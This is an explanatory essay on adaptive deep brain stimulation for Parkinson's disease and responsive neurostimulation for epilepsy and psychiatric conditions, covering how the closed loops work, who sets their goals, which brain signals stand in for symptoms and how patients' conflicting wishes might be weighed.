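# Whose Goals Adaptive Brain Stimulators Serve

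## How self-adjusting brain stimulators work and who makes the decisions

A self-adjusting brain stimulator is an implant that records electrical activity in the brain and automatically adjusts its stimulation in response. Doctors use two main kinds, adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and responsive neurostimulation for epilepsy. Engineers call the arrangement a closed loop because the device's measurements determine its next action, which changes the next measurement.

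In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain and connects them under the skin to a pulse generator, usually in the chest. For Parkinson's disease, the electrodes go into one of two small structures involved in movement, the subthalamic nucleus or the internal globus pallidus. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. It approved a Medtronic system for tremor in 1997 and for Parkinson's disease more broadly in 2002, according to its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025). Nearly everyone treated since then has had continuous DBS, in which the settings stay the same until a person changes them.

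### Why fixed settings fall short

Parkinson's symptoms change through the day. The main drug, levodopa, replaces a missing brain chemical, and each dose takes effect, peaks and wears off. Patients speak of "on" hours, when the drug is working, and "off" hours, when slowness and stiffness return. Off periods can begin within two years of starting levodopa, and the FDA estimates that about 40% of patients develop dyskinesia (involuntary movements) after four to six years on the drug.

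Continuous DBS delivers the same current throughout these hours. A setting high enough for the bad hour before the next pill may be too strong an hour after the pill, when the drug and stimulation together can cause dyskinesia. Strong stimulation can also impair speech. A setting mild enough for the hour after the pill leaves the patient slow and stiff later on. The clinician therefore chooses a compromise, which for some patients works poorly at both times.

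Adaptive DBS varies the strength of stimulation in response to beta power, the strength of brain rhythms at about 13 to 30 cycles per second. Beta power tends to be high when a patient is "off" (symptoms are poorly controlled) and low when the patient is "on" (symptoms are well controlled), so the device turns stimulation up when beta power is high and down when it is low. The idea is plausible, but Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* and found no clear superiority over continuous DBS, only signs of benefit in selected patients.

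### Two epilepsy implants, one of which only warned

Epilepsy poses a different problem because there may be nothing to treat for most of the day until a seizure starts. The responsive neurostimulation (RNS) system, made by the Californian company NeuroPace, records brain activity through electrodes at or near the place where a patient's seizures begin. When it detects a pattern resembling the start of a seizure, it delivers a brief burst of stimulation.

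The seizure advisory device, which the American company NeuroVista tested in a small group of Australian patients, also recorded from the brain continuously, but it delivered no stimulation. It estimated the risk of a seizure and showed it as a coloured light on a handheld unit. The patient then chose whether to take a fast-acting drug, get out of the swimming pool, ring a relative or ignore the light. An algorithm still produced the estimate, and somebody had to decide how many false alarms to accept for each seizure caught. With RNS and adaptive DBS, the implant itself goes from measurement to treatment, often too fast for anyone to consider the step.

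### When the devices reached patients

NeuroPace applied to the FDA for approval of RNS in July 2010 and received it in November 2013, according to its archived announcements. Adaptive DBS came to most countries much later. Medtronic has sold it in Japan since May 2020. European approval followed on 13 January 2025, and Medtronic (2025) reported that a neurologist in Amsterdam had programmed the first European patient that day. The FDA approved it on 20 February 2025.

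Patients could start the same day because nobody needed an operation. The adaptive software was already in Medtronic's Percept implants but switched off, and the FDA notes that clinicians can enable it in people who received a Percept earlier. When Medtronic (2025) announced the American approval, it said it had supplied Percept devices to more than 40,000 patients. Fierce Biotech's *DBS startup Newronika nets European approval for adaptive Parkinson's therapy* described the European rollout as "essentially" a software update.

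That article was mainly about a competitor, Newronika of Milan, which won European approval for its own adaptive system later in 2025. Newronika announced approval of the latest version in July 2026 (Newronika, 2026). At the end of September, it reported the first implant in ADVENT, an international trial comparing adaptive with conventional DBS (Newronika, 2026).

### Once round the loop

*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest description of the machinery. It sets out the methods of ADAPT-PD, the Medtronic trial behind the American approval, and divides the Percept stimulator into the standard parts of a control system. For one participant, clinicians steered the stimulation using a peak in the activity of the right subthalamic nucleus at 16.6 cycles per second, about 2.3 millionths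 of a volt in size.

1. *Sensor.* The leads that deliver the pulses also pick up the local field potential, the summed electrical activity of many nerve cells near the electrode. The device samples it 250 times a second.
2. *Control signal.* From those samples the device calculates the power in a narrow band, 5 cycles per second wide, around the chosen peak. The result is a single number.
3. *Comparison.* The device compares that number with one or two thresholds. The outcome is "above" or "below", or "between" where there are two.
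4. *Controller.* A rule turns the outcome into a command: more stimulation if the signal is above, less if it is below, and never beyond the limits that the clinician has entered. Depending on the mode, the change takes a quarter of a second or several minutes.
5. *Stimulation.* The pulse generator delivers the new strength.
6. *Brain.* Stimulation tends to suppress beta power, so the next measurement comes out lower, and the loop starts again.

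Much of the information the sensor picks up never reaches the controller, which receives only one of two or three possible states, whatever the person is doing or feeling.

The measurement is also affected by what engineers call disturbances. Stanslaski and colleagues list medication, movement and the heartbeat among them, although patients take pills and lift their arms on purpose. When levodopa lowers beta power, the device should respond because the patient needs less stimulation. It should not respond when an arm movement contaminates the recording, but the controller applies the same rule even though the reading is no longer meaningful. The Percept averages the signal and waits for a change to last before acting on it, but Koeglsperger and colleagues consider such safeguards inadequate against movement.

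In a 24-hour recording from one ADAPT-PD participant, the signal fell overnight and the stimulation decreased in response, though nobody had programmed a night setting. Less current during sleep may be just what a patient needs, or it may leave them too stiff to turn over in bed. The loop doesn't measure anything that would distinguish the two.

### How much today's implants learn

Adaptive brain stimulators learn very little. They are called adaptive because they adjust the stimulation, but they follow a fixed rule, much as a household thermostat does when it adjusts the heating. In the system that the FDA approved, the clinician chooses a frequency band, one of two modes, the thresholds, the upper and lower stimulation limits and several time delays. The device applies these settings until a clinician enters new ones.

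The beta signal shifts as the disease progresses and as doctors change the medication, but the thresholds do not adjust with it. Koeglsperger and colleagues therefore want clinicians to review the thresholds periodically. They describe the clinician's job as moving from repeated manual adjustment towards supervising the signal.

The same review covers adaptive platforms from four manufacturers and finds that their controllers typically use one or two thresholds. It presents machine-learning models, which would be trained outside the body and then run on the implant, as a way to improve future devices, and lists "AI-driven adaptive control" among the longer-term goals. *BRAIN Initiative Research Leads to FDA Approval of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, an account from the US National Institutes of Health programme that funded much of the early work, describes a study that will use artificial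 intelligence to adjust settings automatically, with the aim of "continuously learning" a patient's needs by day and night.

RNS has gone further in learning from data, though apparently not inside the implant. In May 2026 NeuroPace (2026) announced FDA approval of ECoG Assistant, its first AI tool, which it developed using 124,450 brain recordings labelled by epilepsy specialists. The tool flags recordings for physicians to review and charts when they occur. NeuroPace presents it as support for physicians' decisions and announced no change to how the implant detects seizures or stimulates. The tool could still affect treatment indirectly, because a physician who reads only the flagged recordings will set up the device based on them.

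### Four things called the goal

When people talk about the "goal" of an adaptive stimulator, they may mean a voltage, a symptom, a trial result or something about a person's life. Most of the trouble in this subject comes from switching between these meanings.

The threshold is the only goal in the device. In two-threshold mode, the controller works to keep beta power between the thresholds, and by that standard the device is working correctly whenever beta power is in that range.

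The *symptom* is the reason anyone cares about the number. Beta power is a proxy for slowness and stiffness, and according to Koeglsperger and colleagues it does not track tremor. A patient whose main complaint is a shaking hand could therefore have beta power in range and the hand still shaking. (Oddly, patients with tremor have not done worse in recent trials. The review's authors suggest that something other than the particular control rule may be producing part of the benefit.)

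The *trial outcome* is what researchers count. In ADAPT-PD it was good on-time, the hours of the day with symptoms controlled and no troublesome involuntary movements, which participants recorded in diaries over three days. Under the original plan, as Stanslaski and colleagues describe it, the trial would succeed if more than half of the participants had similar good on-time under adaptive and continuous stimulation. The official target was therefore to do about as well as the older treatment, which is much less than a patient would expect from the publicity for adaptive DBS.

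*What the patient wants from life* might be to speak clearly on the telephone, keep a job or sleep through the night. Researchers seldom measure anything close to it. In *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology*, Haag, Starke and colleagues reviewed 66 clinical studies of closed-loop devices, including RNS and adaptive DBS, and found that 15 had assessed quality of life after treatment and only 9 before it. Even quality-of-life scores come from standard questionnaires with the same items for everyone, so they may miss what a particular patient wants.

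Some evidence suggests that patients' own judgement can differ from the trial outcome. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that about 45% of ADAPT-PD patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though their good on-time was worse with it than with continuous DBS. The reviewers suggest that these patients may have valued steadier days, or a sense of confidence that the diary did not record. That could be right, but the patients also knew when they were on the new treatment, and enthusiasm for it could produce the same preference. The trial cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

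The distinction matters because different people can fix different failures. A clinician can correct a badly placed threshold in one appointment. If beta power is the wrong proxy for a patient, the right signal may be one the device cannot use, and only the manufacturer can change that. Researchers and regulators are responsible for fixing trial outcomes that leave out what patients care about.

### Who decides what

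| Party | Decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Patient | Whether to have the implant and accept adaptive mode; when to take medication; when to pause adaptation |
| Family | Whether to provide the day-to-day help that some patients need to run the device |
| Clinician | Whom to offer the treatment; the signal, mode, thresholds and stimulation limits |
| Manufacturer | Which signals the device can use, which settings exist, their ranges and their starting values |
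| Researcher | Who enters a trial and what counts as success |
| Regulator | Whether a company may sell the device, for which patients and on what evidence |
| Payer | Whether insurance or a public health system covers the cost |

Clinicians hold most of the power over any one patient's settings, but they choose from options set by the manufacturer. Even the patient's pause button returns the device to a fixed level that the clinician programmed. The approved adaptive system accepts control signals only between 8 and 30 cycles per second, so a neurologist who believes that a faster rhythm tracks a patient's symptoms better cannot select it. In the fast, single-threshold mode, a signal that crosses the threshold on one side of the brain changes stimulation on both sides. Stanslaski and colleagues call this a design decision, made partly to avoid under-stimulating the other side. The decision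 may well be sensible, but engineers made it for every patient who uses that mode.

Families have the least formal power of anyone in the table, but treatment can depend on them. The FDA rules out DBS for people who cannot operate the patient controller themselves and have nobody to help, so a patient may be eligible only because a spouse is willing to help.

Medtronic also has overlapping roles. It makes the Percept, its staff helped write up the ADAPT-PD methods, and it developed the questionnaire that asked participants which kind of stimulation they preferred. An independent committee advised the company on safety and scientific merit, as is normal for a trial like this, but Medtronic still chose the questions about patients' preferences.

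Regulators can overrule a company and, in effect, its satisfied trial participants. NeuroPace wanted to offer RNS for idiopathic generalized epilepsy, in which seizures involve both sides of the brain from the start. NeuroPace (2026) reported in July that the FDA had found the application "not approvable in its current form" and wanted more clinical evidence. The company's own figures showed a median 77% fall in the most severe type of seizure at 18 months, and more than 90% of patients said they had improved.

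Insurers also decide whether to pay for an approved device. The US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, agreed to add-on payments for RNS in August 2014, nine months after the FDA let NeuroPace sell it.

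## Deciding what the stimulation is for

Before a clinician can choose a signal or a threshold, somebody has to decide which problem the stimulator should treat. Most people with Parkinson's disease have several problems, and a current that loosens a stiff arm may slur speech or make a leg harder to swing. Whoever chooses the target symptom therefore also decides which other symptoms the patient will put up with.

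### Starting from the patient's own complaint

In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues (2024) let patients make much of this choice. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), they recruited four men whose symptoms still fluctuated under carefully adjusted continuous DBS. Each man named the movement problem that bothered him most, and the team built his controller to target it, using a fast brain rhythm called entrained gamma as the signal.

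An earlier version covering three patients, *Personalized chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation outperforms conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2023), describes how each patient worked with a neurologist to choose a problem to treat. Two chose slowness, and the third chose dystonia (sustained, often painful muscle contraction) in his legs. The team then identified a second problem for each man, the worst one at the opposite end of his medication cycle, such as dyskinesia or slurred speech. They aimed to reduce the first problem without aggravating the second. If they had tracked only slowness, they could have produced a good result by stimulating harder all day, regardless of the effect on the patient's speech.

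The devices then switched between adaptive and continuous stimulation in random order, every two to seven days, until each man had spent about a month on each mode. Nobody told the patients which mode was running. Every evening they reported how long their symptoms had lasted. UCSF's *Taming Parkinson’s Disease with Intelligent Brain Pacemakers* (2024) reported a 50% reduction in the most bothersome symptom, measured as a share of waking time. At that rate, a man who had been slow for four hours a day would have been slow for two.

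With adaptive stimulation, the opposite symptom stayed about the same in two of the first three patients and improved in the third. NIH's *Personalized deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2024) adds that the stimulation did not worsen mood or sleep.

The blinding was imperfect because, according to Physics World's *Adaptive deep brain stimulation reduces Parkinson’s disease symptoms*, three of the four men could often tell when they were in adaptive mode by how much better they felt. That is encouraging, but enthusiasm for the new treatment may have influenced their diaries, as it may have influenced preferences in ADAPT-PD. Wrist monitors gave some independent support, recording smaller swings in symptoms in the two early patients whose symptoms they could detect. They could not detect the third man's leg dystonia, so the team had to rely on his own reports.

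Relief from a chosen symptom didn't always improve broader measures either. One of the first three patients spent much less time with the slowness he had complained of, yet his quality-of-life score hardly changed. He was already rating his health at about 90%, which left little room for improvement.

The trial also departed from much of the earlier laboratory work, which had aimed to use less electricity. During waking hours, the first three patients received about 15% more electrical energy in adaptive mode than in continuous mode. They could tolerate stronger stimulation in their slow hours because the device reduced it at other times.

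The patients could choose only a movement problem, so anyone troubled most by mood would have had to name a second choice. *Clinician and patient perspectives on meaningful Parkinson's disease impacts for digital assessment* cites a survey by Politis and colleagues in which people with advanced Parkinson's ranked failing response to medication, mood problems and drooling as their worst troubles. Tremor came fifth and falls ninth, and no other classical movement symptom made the top ten. The UCSF team monitored depression, anxiety and apathy only to avoid making them worse.

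### A dose of medicine, a walk or a single step

The UCSF controllers followed the rise and fall of levodopa. In the first three patients, periods of stronger stimulation averaged about an hour and a half, and periods of weaker stimulation about 40 minutes. That pace suits symptoms that come and go with pills, but it is much too slow to help with the movements of walking. Two studies published on the same day in June 2026 aimed to improve walking but defined the task differently.

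In *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* (2026), Louie, Balakid and colleagues timed stimulation to each step. In five people with electrodes in the internal globus pallidus and on the surface of the brain, they searched for a signal that changed whenever the opposite leg swung forward. Stimulation then rose from half to full strength during the swing and fell back afterwards.

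Three of the five patients went on to a blinded comparison at home, with eight to ten days on each of three settings: continuous DBS, step-timed stimulation that increased during the swing, and a reversed version that decreased during the swing. Patients reported fewer falls with the increasing version. The odds of a day in a lower fall category were about four times as high as under continuous DBS, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 20, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. The reversed version had no clear effect on falls. It lengthened strides more (by 4.7%, against 0.9%), while the increasing version evened out left and right steps more. Anyone choosing between the two would have to decide which of these improvements matters most.

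Neither version reduced freezing, in which a person's feet suddenly seem stuck to the floor. One patient fell less often with the rising version but froze more. Patients were also less likely to report an improvement in stiffness under either adaptive setting. Most of the bad days for symptoms came from one woman, who had little to gain on falls or freezing because she recorded neither under any setting, including continuous DBS.

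*Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as reducing falls "without worsening global motor control". That roughly matches the clinicians' examination scores, but it leaves out the stiffness that patients recorded in their diaries.

Scafa, de Seta and colleagues (2026), in *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson’s disease*, worked with a coarser distinction, between sitting and walking. They recorded from 35 people to learn how activity in the subthalamic nucleus changes between sitting, standing and walking, and then treated four others whose walking had remained poor. In all four, the best strength for walking conflicted with the best strength for something else:

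- The first patient needed strong stimulation for a stiff arm, but it interfered with his or her right leg.
- The second froze less with more current, at the cost of a stiffer neck and worse speech.
- The third had leg dystonia that eased with less current, which made the arms stiffer.
- The fourth could walk further with more current but developed dyskinesia.

A single rule such as "more stimulation when walking" would therefore have suited two of the four patients and harmed the other two. The team gave each patient two stimulation strengths and had the implant switch between them. On a walking course designed to provoke freezing, the second patient froze on all six runs with continuous DBS and on one of six with the new method. These results are promising, but the tests were very short. Outside the laboratory, each patient used the system for 17 to 41 minutes.

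The fourth patient had already spent three months on adaptive DBS controlled by beta power. He was satisfied overall and reported better sleep, but he kept turning the stimulation up by hand when he walked. The controller was tracking his medication, and his remaining complaint was that his legs felt heavy on long walks. His overrides are good evidence that the device's objective did not match his own.

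| Study | What the controller follows | When stimulation changes | People treated | Work to set it up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oehrn and colleagues | Effects of medication | Over minutes to hours | 4 | Seven stages in the clinic and at home, after 11 to 31 months of adjusting continuous DBS (first three patients) |
| Scafa and colleagues | Sitting or walking | When the activity changes | 4 | One screening session and two full days, which included testing |
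| Louie and colleagues | Each swing of a leg | Within about half a second | 5 in the clinic, 3 of them at home | An average of 6.4 visits of about 5 hours each |

The last figure comes to about 32 hours per patient, with specialists present. Few ordinary clinics could spare that much time, and the rest will tend to offer whichever aim the manufacturer has made easy to program. Patients also cannot simply ask for all three aims at once. The implant that Scafa and colleagues used could follow only one frequency band on each side of the brain and distinguish only two states, so an outside computer had to keep track of the medication.

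Aims can also go out of date. One of the five people in the step-timing study needed a wheelchair before the home comparison began.

### When the target is a mood or an urge

A man who wants to walk further usually wants to whether the stimulator is on or off. Psychiatric stimulation is harder to judge because it acts on moods and urges, which help determine what a person wants.

The effect on mood can also depend on who receives the stimulation. Fleeting and colleagues report preliminary findings that electrodes connected to one depression-related circuit relieved depression in people who were severely depressed beforehand but brought it on in people who had not been depressed.

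Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021) described the first well-known closed-loop case in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*. Their patient was a 36-year-old woman whose depression had not responded to other treatments. Over ten days, the team stimulated different places in her brain through temporary electrodes and asked how she felt each time. Stimulation near the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, made her feel better. Fast activity in her amygdala, a region involved in emotion, tended to be stronger when her symptoms were worse.

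The team then implanted an RNS device, normally an epilepsy treatment, and programmed it to stimulate the first place when it detected the pattern in the second. Her score on a standard depression scale fell from 33 to 14 soon after treatment began, and within months it was below 10, which counts as remission. A single case can't show how much of this improvement the stimulation caused. The device's objective came from her own reports over those ten days, which determined what counted as "better". Afterwards the device could deliver up to about 300 six-second bursts a day without further input from her.

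In *Pilot study of responsive nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation for loss-of-control eating*, Shivacharan, Rolle and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of implant in two people with severe obesity who had eating binges they felt unable to stop. The device stimulated the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, when it detected slow brain activity that the team had linked to craving. Over six months both patients had fewer binges and lost weight.

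*Brain activity associated with breakthrough food preoccupation in an individual on tirzepatide* (Choi et al., 2025) later reported on a third patient. While she was taking tirzepatide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, the slow activity and her preoccupation with food were both low for some months and then returned. Doctors who prescribe such drugs also act on what a patient wants to eat, but the implant, unlike the drugs, can act on one particular urge as it forms.

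In the eating study, two of a patient's own wishes conflict. In the clinic she wants to be free of the craving, but in the kitchen that evening she wants the food. The stimulator serves the first wish by weakening the second. Most people would call that help, because the patient asked for it and would probably still endorse it the next morning. But the instruction to do what the patient wants is incomplete, because someone has to specify which want and at what time.

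### Two requests from ordinary DBS

Doctors faced this problem before closed-loop psychiatry existed. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. As his doctors raised the voltage during testing, he became happier, until the feeling was overwhelming. He and his doctors agreed on a moderate level that controlled his anxiety. The next day he asked for a slightly higher voltage because he wanted to feel happier over the coming weeks, and the doctor refused.

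*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease. Stimulation let him move but made him manic, and drugs did not control the mania. His doctors could find no setting that let him move without impairing his judgement. When they reduced the stimulation, he regained his judgement but became so disabled that he needed constant nursing.

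The patient had to choose between a nursing home, where he would have a clear mind, and keeping the stimulation that let him move, which meant admission to a psychiatric hospital. His doctors asked him while the stimulation was reduced, when they judged him competent to answer. He chose to be able to move, and the hospital admitted him with the stimulator on.

### Which wish should count

One reason to follow a patient's present wish about stimulation is that only the patient will feel its effects directly. Psychiatry already relies on patients to say how bad they feel, so it would be odd to trust the man with anxiety when he rated his distress but ignore him when he said he would like to be happier.

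A serious objection is that stimulation may have produced the wish. When a manic patient asks to stay manic, the stimulation has helped to form that opinion. But the objection goes too far if it rules out every wish that depends on the state of someone's brain. Untreated depression also shapes wishes, including the wish to refuse treatment. A better test is whether the person can understand the alternatives, weigh them and give much the same answer on another day. The man's request to be happier met that test fairly well. He made it a day after the experiment, at a moderate setting, and he had already experienced the higher ones.

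The case for following a patient's earlier wish is strongest for cravings. A patient who asks for help against binges already expects to want to binge, so letting a later craving cancel her request would defeat the treatment. Leentjens and colleagues reasoned similarly when they asked their patient in the state in which he could think clearly.

Against this, an earlier self can be badly informed. Someone who has never been free of depression doesn't know what life without it will be like, and may reasonably change her mind about how much stimulation she wants. The Parkinson's patient had at least lived in both conditions. Even so, he made his choice while almost unable to move, which is hardly a neutral position from which to compare the two. His clear-headed answer deserved more weight than anything he said while manic, but I would be wary of treating it as final for years. ​

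Clinicians have their own claim to decide, because they know more about the risks and remain responsible for harm. A patient's request does not oblige them to provide something they think is dangerous. Mania can also ruin a family's finances or end a marriage before the patient notices a problem. Relatives often see the change first, which is one reason some philosophers treat agency as depending partly on relationships.

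A neurologist can say which voltage is likely to cause mania, but no medical test can show how happy a person ought to be, or whether moving freely is worth living on a psychiatric ward. A doctor who refuses to raise the stimulation beyond what produces "normal" happiness is applying a view about what medicine is for. That view may be defensible, particularly when nobody knows the long-term effects of the higher setting, but the doctor should tell the patient that it is a view.

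The most reasonable division of authority lets clinicians veto dangerous settings and lets the patient choose among the tolerable lives that remain. Clinicians should ask the patient more than once and, where it is safe, at more than one setting. If the answers agree, clinicians have little reason to overrule them. If the answers differ, clinicians should follow, for a limited period, the one the patient gave when they better understood the choice, and then ask again.

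The timing of those conversations matters more with closed-loop devices. Both men in the older cases had ordinary DBS, so a doctor considered the request before the setting changed. With a closed-loop implant for depression or craving, the patient and clinician have to agree beforehand on what will count as a change of mind, because the device will otherwise keep acting on the first answer many times a day.

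## Choosing a brain signal to stand for the goal

A patient and a neurologist may agree that the stimulator should treat slowness, but an implanted electrode picks up only voltages. Somebody has to find a feature of those voltages that rises and falls with the symptom, and the device then responds to that feature. Van Wijk, de Bie and Beudel (2022), in *A systematic review of local field potential physiomarkers in Parkinson’s disease*, want such a signal to indicate symptom severity, be detectable in every patient and suit the available technology. A closed loop also needs a signal that changes when treatment works, so that the device can turn the stimulation back down.

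Beta power meets each of these requirements only in part.

### How many patients have a usable beta signal

In ADAPT-PD, clinicians looked for a peak, a narrow band of frequencies that stood out above its neighbours. Stanslaski and colleagues report that they found one in 84.8% of participants on medication and 91.5% off it. *Inconsistent subthalamic local field potential beta activity* (Scherer, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of only 47%, based on recordings from seven DBS centres, some made during surgery and some afterwards.

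Most of that gap arises because the ADAPT-PD percentages cover anyone with a peak on at least one side of the brain, while the 47% covers only people with beta on both sides. When Scherer and colleagues counted patients with beta on at least one side, they got 83.5%, almost the same as ADAPT-PD. The results still differ for both sides, where ADAPT-PD found peaks in 65.2% of participants on medication and 78% off it.

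Several choices could explain the rest. ADAPT-PD accepted any peak between 8 and 30 cycles per second. That range includes the slower alpha rhythm, which supplied 31% of the peaks off medication. Scherer and colleagues started their range at 12. The width of the band greatly affects how many peaks are found. Gerster, Waterstraat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond beta rhythms*, found a low-beta peak (13 to 20 cycles) in only about half of the subthalamic nuclei they studied, but a peak of some kind in at least 88% when they searched from 8 to 35.

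Some ADAPT-PD doctors had also checked patients for a signal before enrolling them. A quarter of the participants had electrodes in the globus pallidus, and all of them had a usable peak, compared with 78% of those with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus. Scherer and colleagues looked only at the subthalamic nucleus and excluded peaks that did not reappear or came from outside it. If they had kept those peaks, their figure for both sides would have been 55%. Surgery can also temporarily suppress beta, so Koeglsperger and colleagues advise waiting at least a month before starting adaptive DBS.

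Whether a peak is found depends partly on the person or program reading the recording. An automated search of the ADAPT-PD recordings made on medication found peaks in 71.4% of patients.

A patient with a good signal on only one side can still have adaptive DBS, because in the slower, two-threshold mode one signal can control stimulation on both sides. For patients with no reliable signal, Koeglsperger and colleagues recommend continuous DBS. The nucleus may still be firing abnormally in these patients. Scherer and colleagues found two groups of nerve cells firing at nearly opposite points in the beta cycle. They suggest that if the groups' signals partly cancel out, the electrode could record little beta despite widespread abnormal firing, but this explanation still needs confirming.

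### How well it tracks symptoms

According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, beta activity explains about 17% to 20% of the variance in the severity of movement symptoms across patients. The true figure may be lower. Gerster and colleagues pooled 119 patients from five datasets and found a correlation of 0.24 for low beta, which is about 6% of the variance. Earlier studies had a median of 13 patients, far too few to measure such a weak relationship, and more than half of their correlations were not statistically significant.

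But these figures compare different people, whereas an adaptive stimulator compares one person with the same person an hour earlier. Suppose one patient's beta reading is 2 when she moves well and 3 when she is stiff, and another's is 5 and 6. Beta would then be a poor way to tell which patient is stiff, but it would perfectly track stiffness within each patient. A signal may also separate mild patients from severe ones yet fail to track how any one patient's symptoms change during the day.

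There is some evidence that beta follows changes within a person. *Subthalamic beta bursts correlate with dopamine-dependent motor symptoms*, a study of 106 patients, found that the more a patient's beta fell after medication, the more the symptoms eased. Parkinson's is usually worse on one side of the body, so Gerster and colleagues compared the two halves of the brain. Low beta was no higher in the more affected half when they recorded from the pairs of contacts that adaptive devices use. Pairs of contacts that were closer together did show a difference in a wider band, but only off medication.

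Unlike those two studies, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) followed patients from moment to moment in *Device-embedded accelerometry complements neural signals for tracking parkinsonian motor states*. They collected more than 1,900 hours of recordings from 11 people at home while wrist monitors scored slowness every two minutes. Before the patients started stimulation, total low-beta power had no consistent relationship with slowness. The correlation averaged −0.08 and varied from one side of the brain to the other.

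The team's explanation is that total beta power combines a rhythm with background activity spread across all frequencies. As slowness got worse, the rhythm strengthened and the background weakened, so the changes partly cancelled out. The rhythm alone correlated more strongly with slowness, at 0.26 on average, but the correlation weakened once stimulation was on. The Percept calculates total power in its chosen band, including the background.

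This is a serious problem for beta, though perhaps less serious than it looks. Liu and colleagues used the same frequency bands for everyone, while a clinician centres the Percept's band on the patient's own peak, which should capture more of the rhythm. The wrist monitors were also a proxy and may miss symptoms in the legs or trunk. Still, although the 17% to 20% figure doesn't measure how well beta tracks individuals, that doesn't show that beta tracks them well.

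Stimulation suppresses beta, so a lower reading is partly a measure of the stimulation itself. Levodopa, meanwhile, may not change every patient's signal. Gerster and colleagues found that it reduced low beta but left the absolute power of high beta (20 to 30 cycles per second) almost unchanged on average. More than a third of the peaks that ADAPT-PD clinicians identified were in that higher range.

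### Blind spots and false readings

Beta does not track the resting tremor of Parkinson's, which has a rhythm of about 4 to 6 cycles per second, below the range that the approved adaptive system can use. Koeglsperger and colleagues describe beta's links with mood, thinking and sleep as limited and inconsistent, and they know of no robust signal for freezing of gait.

The reading can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with how well the patient is:

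- **Movement**, besides contaminating the recording, changes the beta rhythm itself. Clinicians in ADAPT-PD made use of this when they tested the loop, asking patients to flex their wrists repeatedly and watching the stimulation respond.
- **The heartbeat** produces an electrical signal that can leak into the beta band. Koeglsperger and colleagues warn that such contamination can either trigger stimulation or suppress it. Artefacts of one kind or another left six of the 68 people enrolled in ADAPT-PD without a usable signal.
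- **Sleep** can lower the signal, as in the ADAPT-PD participant whose stimulation fell overnight, and the controller cannot tell that fall from the one that levodopa produces.

*Long‐Term Stability of Spatial Distribution and Peak Dynamics of Subthalamic Beta Power*, a study of 33 patients, found that beta was broadly stable over the years, but that its peak frequency shifted substantially in some hemispheres. If the peak drifted out of the Percept's narrow band, the reading would drop and the device would reduce stimulation, even though the patient's beta was as strong as before.

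### Gamma, movement sensors and asking the patient

The UCSF team used entrained gamma, which locks on to half the stimulation frequency, so at 130 pulses per second it appears at 65 cycles per second. According to *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, a machine-learning search through recordings from the clinic and home identified it as the best guide to when levodopa was working. The controller therefore lowers the current when gamma is strong, the opposite of how a beta controller responds to strong beta.

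In *Gamma entrainment induced by deep brain stimulation*, Mathiopoulou, Habets and colleagues (2025) found the gamma rhythm in 15 of 19 patients on medication. It appeared at an average of 2.2 milliamps and vanished when stimulation stopped. In two patients it also vanished at higher currents. A controller that lowered the current too far could make gamma disappear, wrongly treat that as a sign that the pill had worn off, and raise the current again. Finger tapping also strengthened the rhythm, so gamma does not measure medication alone.

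Liu and colleagues tested a simpler signal, from the movement sensor built into some stimulators. In the eight patients with sensor data, it predicted slowness and dyskinesia better than the brain signals did, with stimulation on or off. They acknowledge that the comparison slightly favored the sensor, because the wrist scores it was predicting also came from movement. A motion sensor may also struggle to distinguish someone who cannot get out of a chair from someone sitting still to read. Even with every signal combined, their model explained only 29% of the variation in slowness before stimulation and 25% during it.

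Patients can report pain, low mood and fear of falling, which none of these sensors measures directly. Koeglsperger and colleagues cite studies in which patients reliably guided the programming of their DBS by rating how they felt on a scale. But nobody can fill in a scale every few seconds, and some people will stop filling it in.

| Signal | Who has it | What it tracks | Response to treatment | Can the implant use it? |
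| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta power | About 85% on at least one side | Slowness and stiffness, with doubts about moment-to-moment tracking | Usually falls with levodopa and stimulation | Yes |
| Entrained gamma | 15 of 19 patients in one study | Whether levodopa is working, and movement | Needs stimulation; disappears at some strengths | Implants can record it, but the approved adaptive mode cannot use it |
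| Movement sensors | Anyone with a suitable implant or willing to wear one | Slowness, dyskinesia, tremor and walking | Changes when movement changes | Some implants contain a sensor; a wearable needs a live connection |
| Patients' reports | Anyone able and willing to answer | Whatever the patient notices, including mood | Changes with symptoms and side effects, but also with expectations | Only through an app or controller, and not continuously |

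Beta's great advantage is in the last column. A combination of signals would probably do better than any single one, and Koeglsperger and colleagues recommend research on combinations, but each added signal is also another thing for the clinician to check.

### How RNS recognises a seizure

Epilepsy looks like an easier problem, since seizures produce distinctive electrical patterns. *Closed-loop Neurostimulation* lists three tools that the RNS device has for finding them: bandpass, line-length and area. The bandpass tool cuts the recorded trace into half-waves, each running from a peak to the next trough or from a trough to the next peak. Their height and duration show whether the trace contains spikes or a rhythm in the chosen frequency range. The line-length tool measures how long the trace would be if you pulled it straight, which increases when the waves become taller or faster. The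 area tool measures how far the trace swings from its baseline, whatever the frequency.

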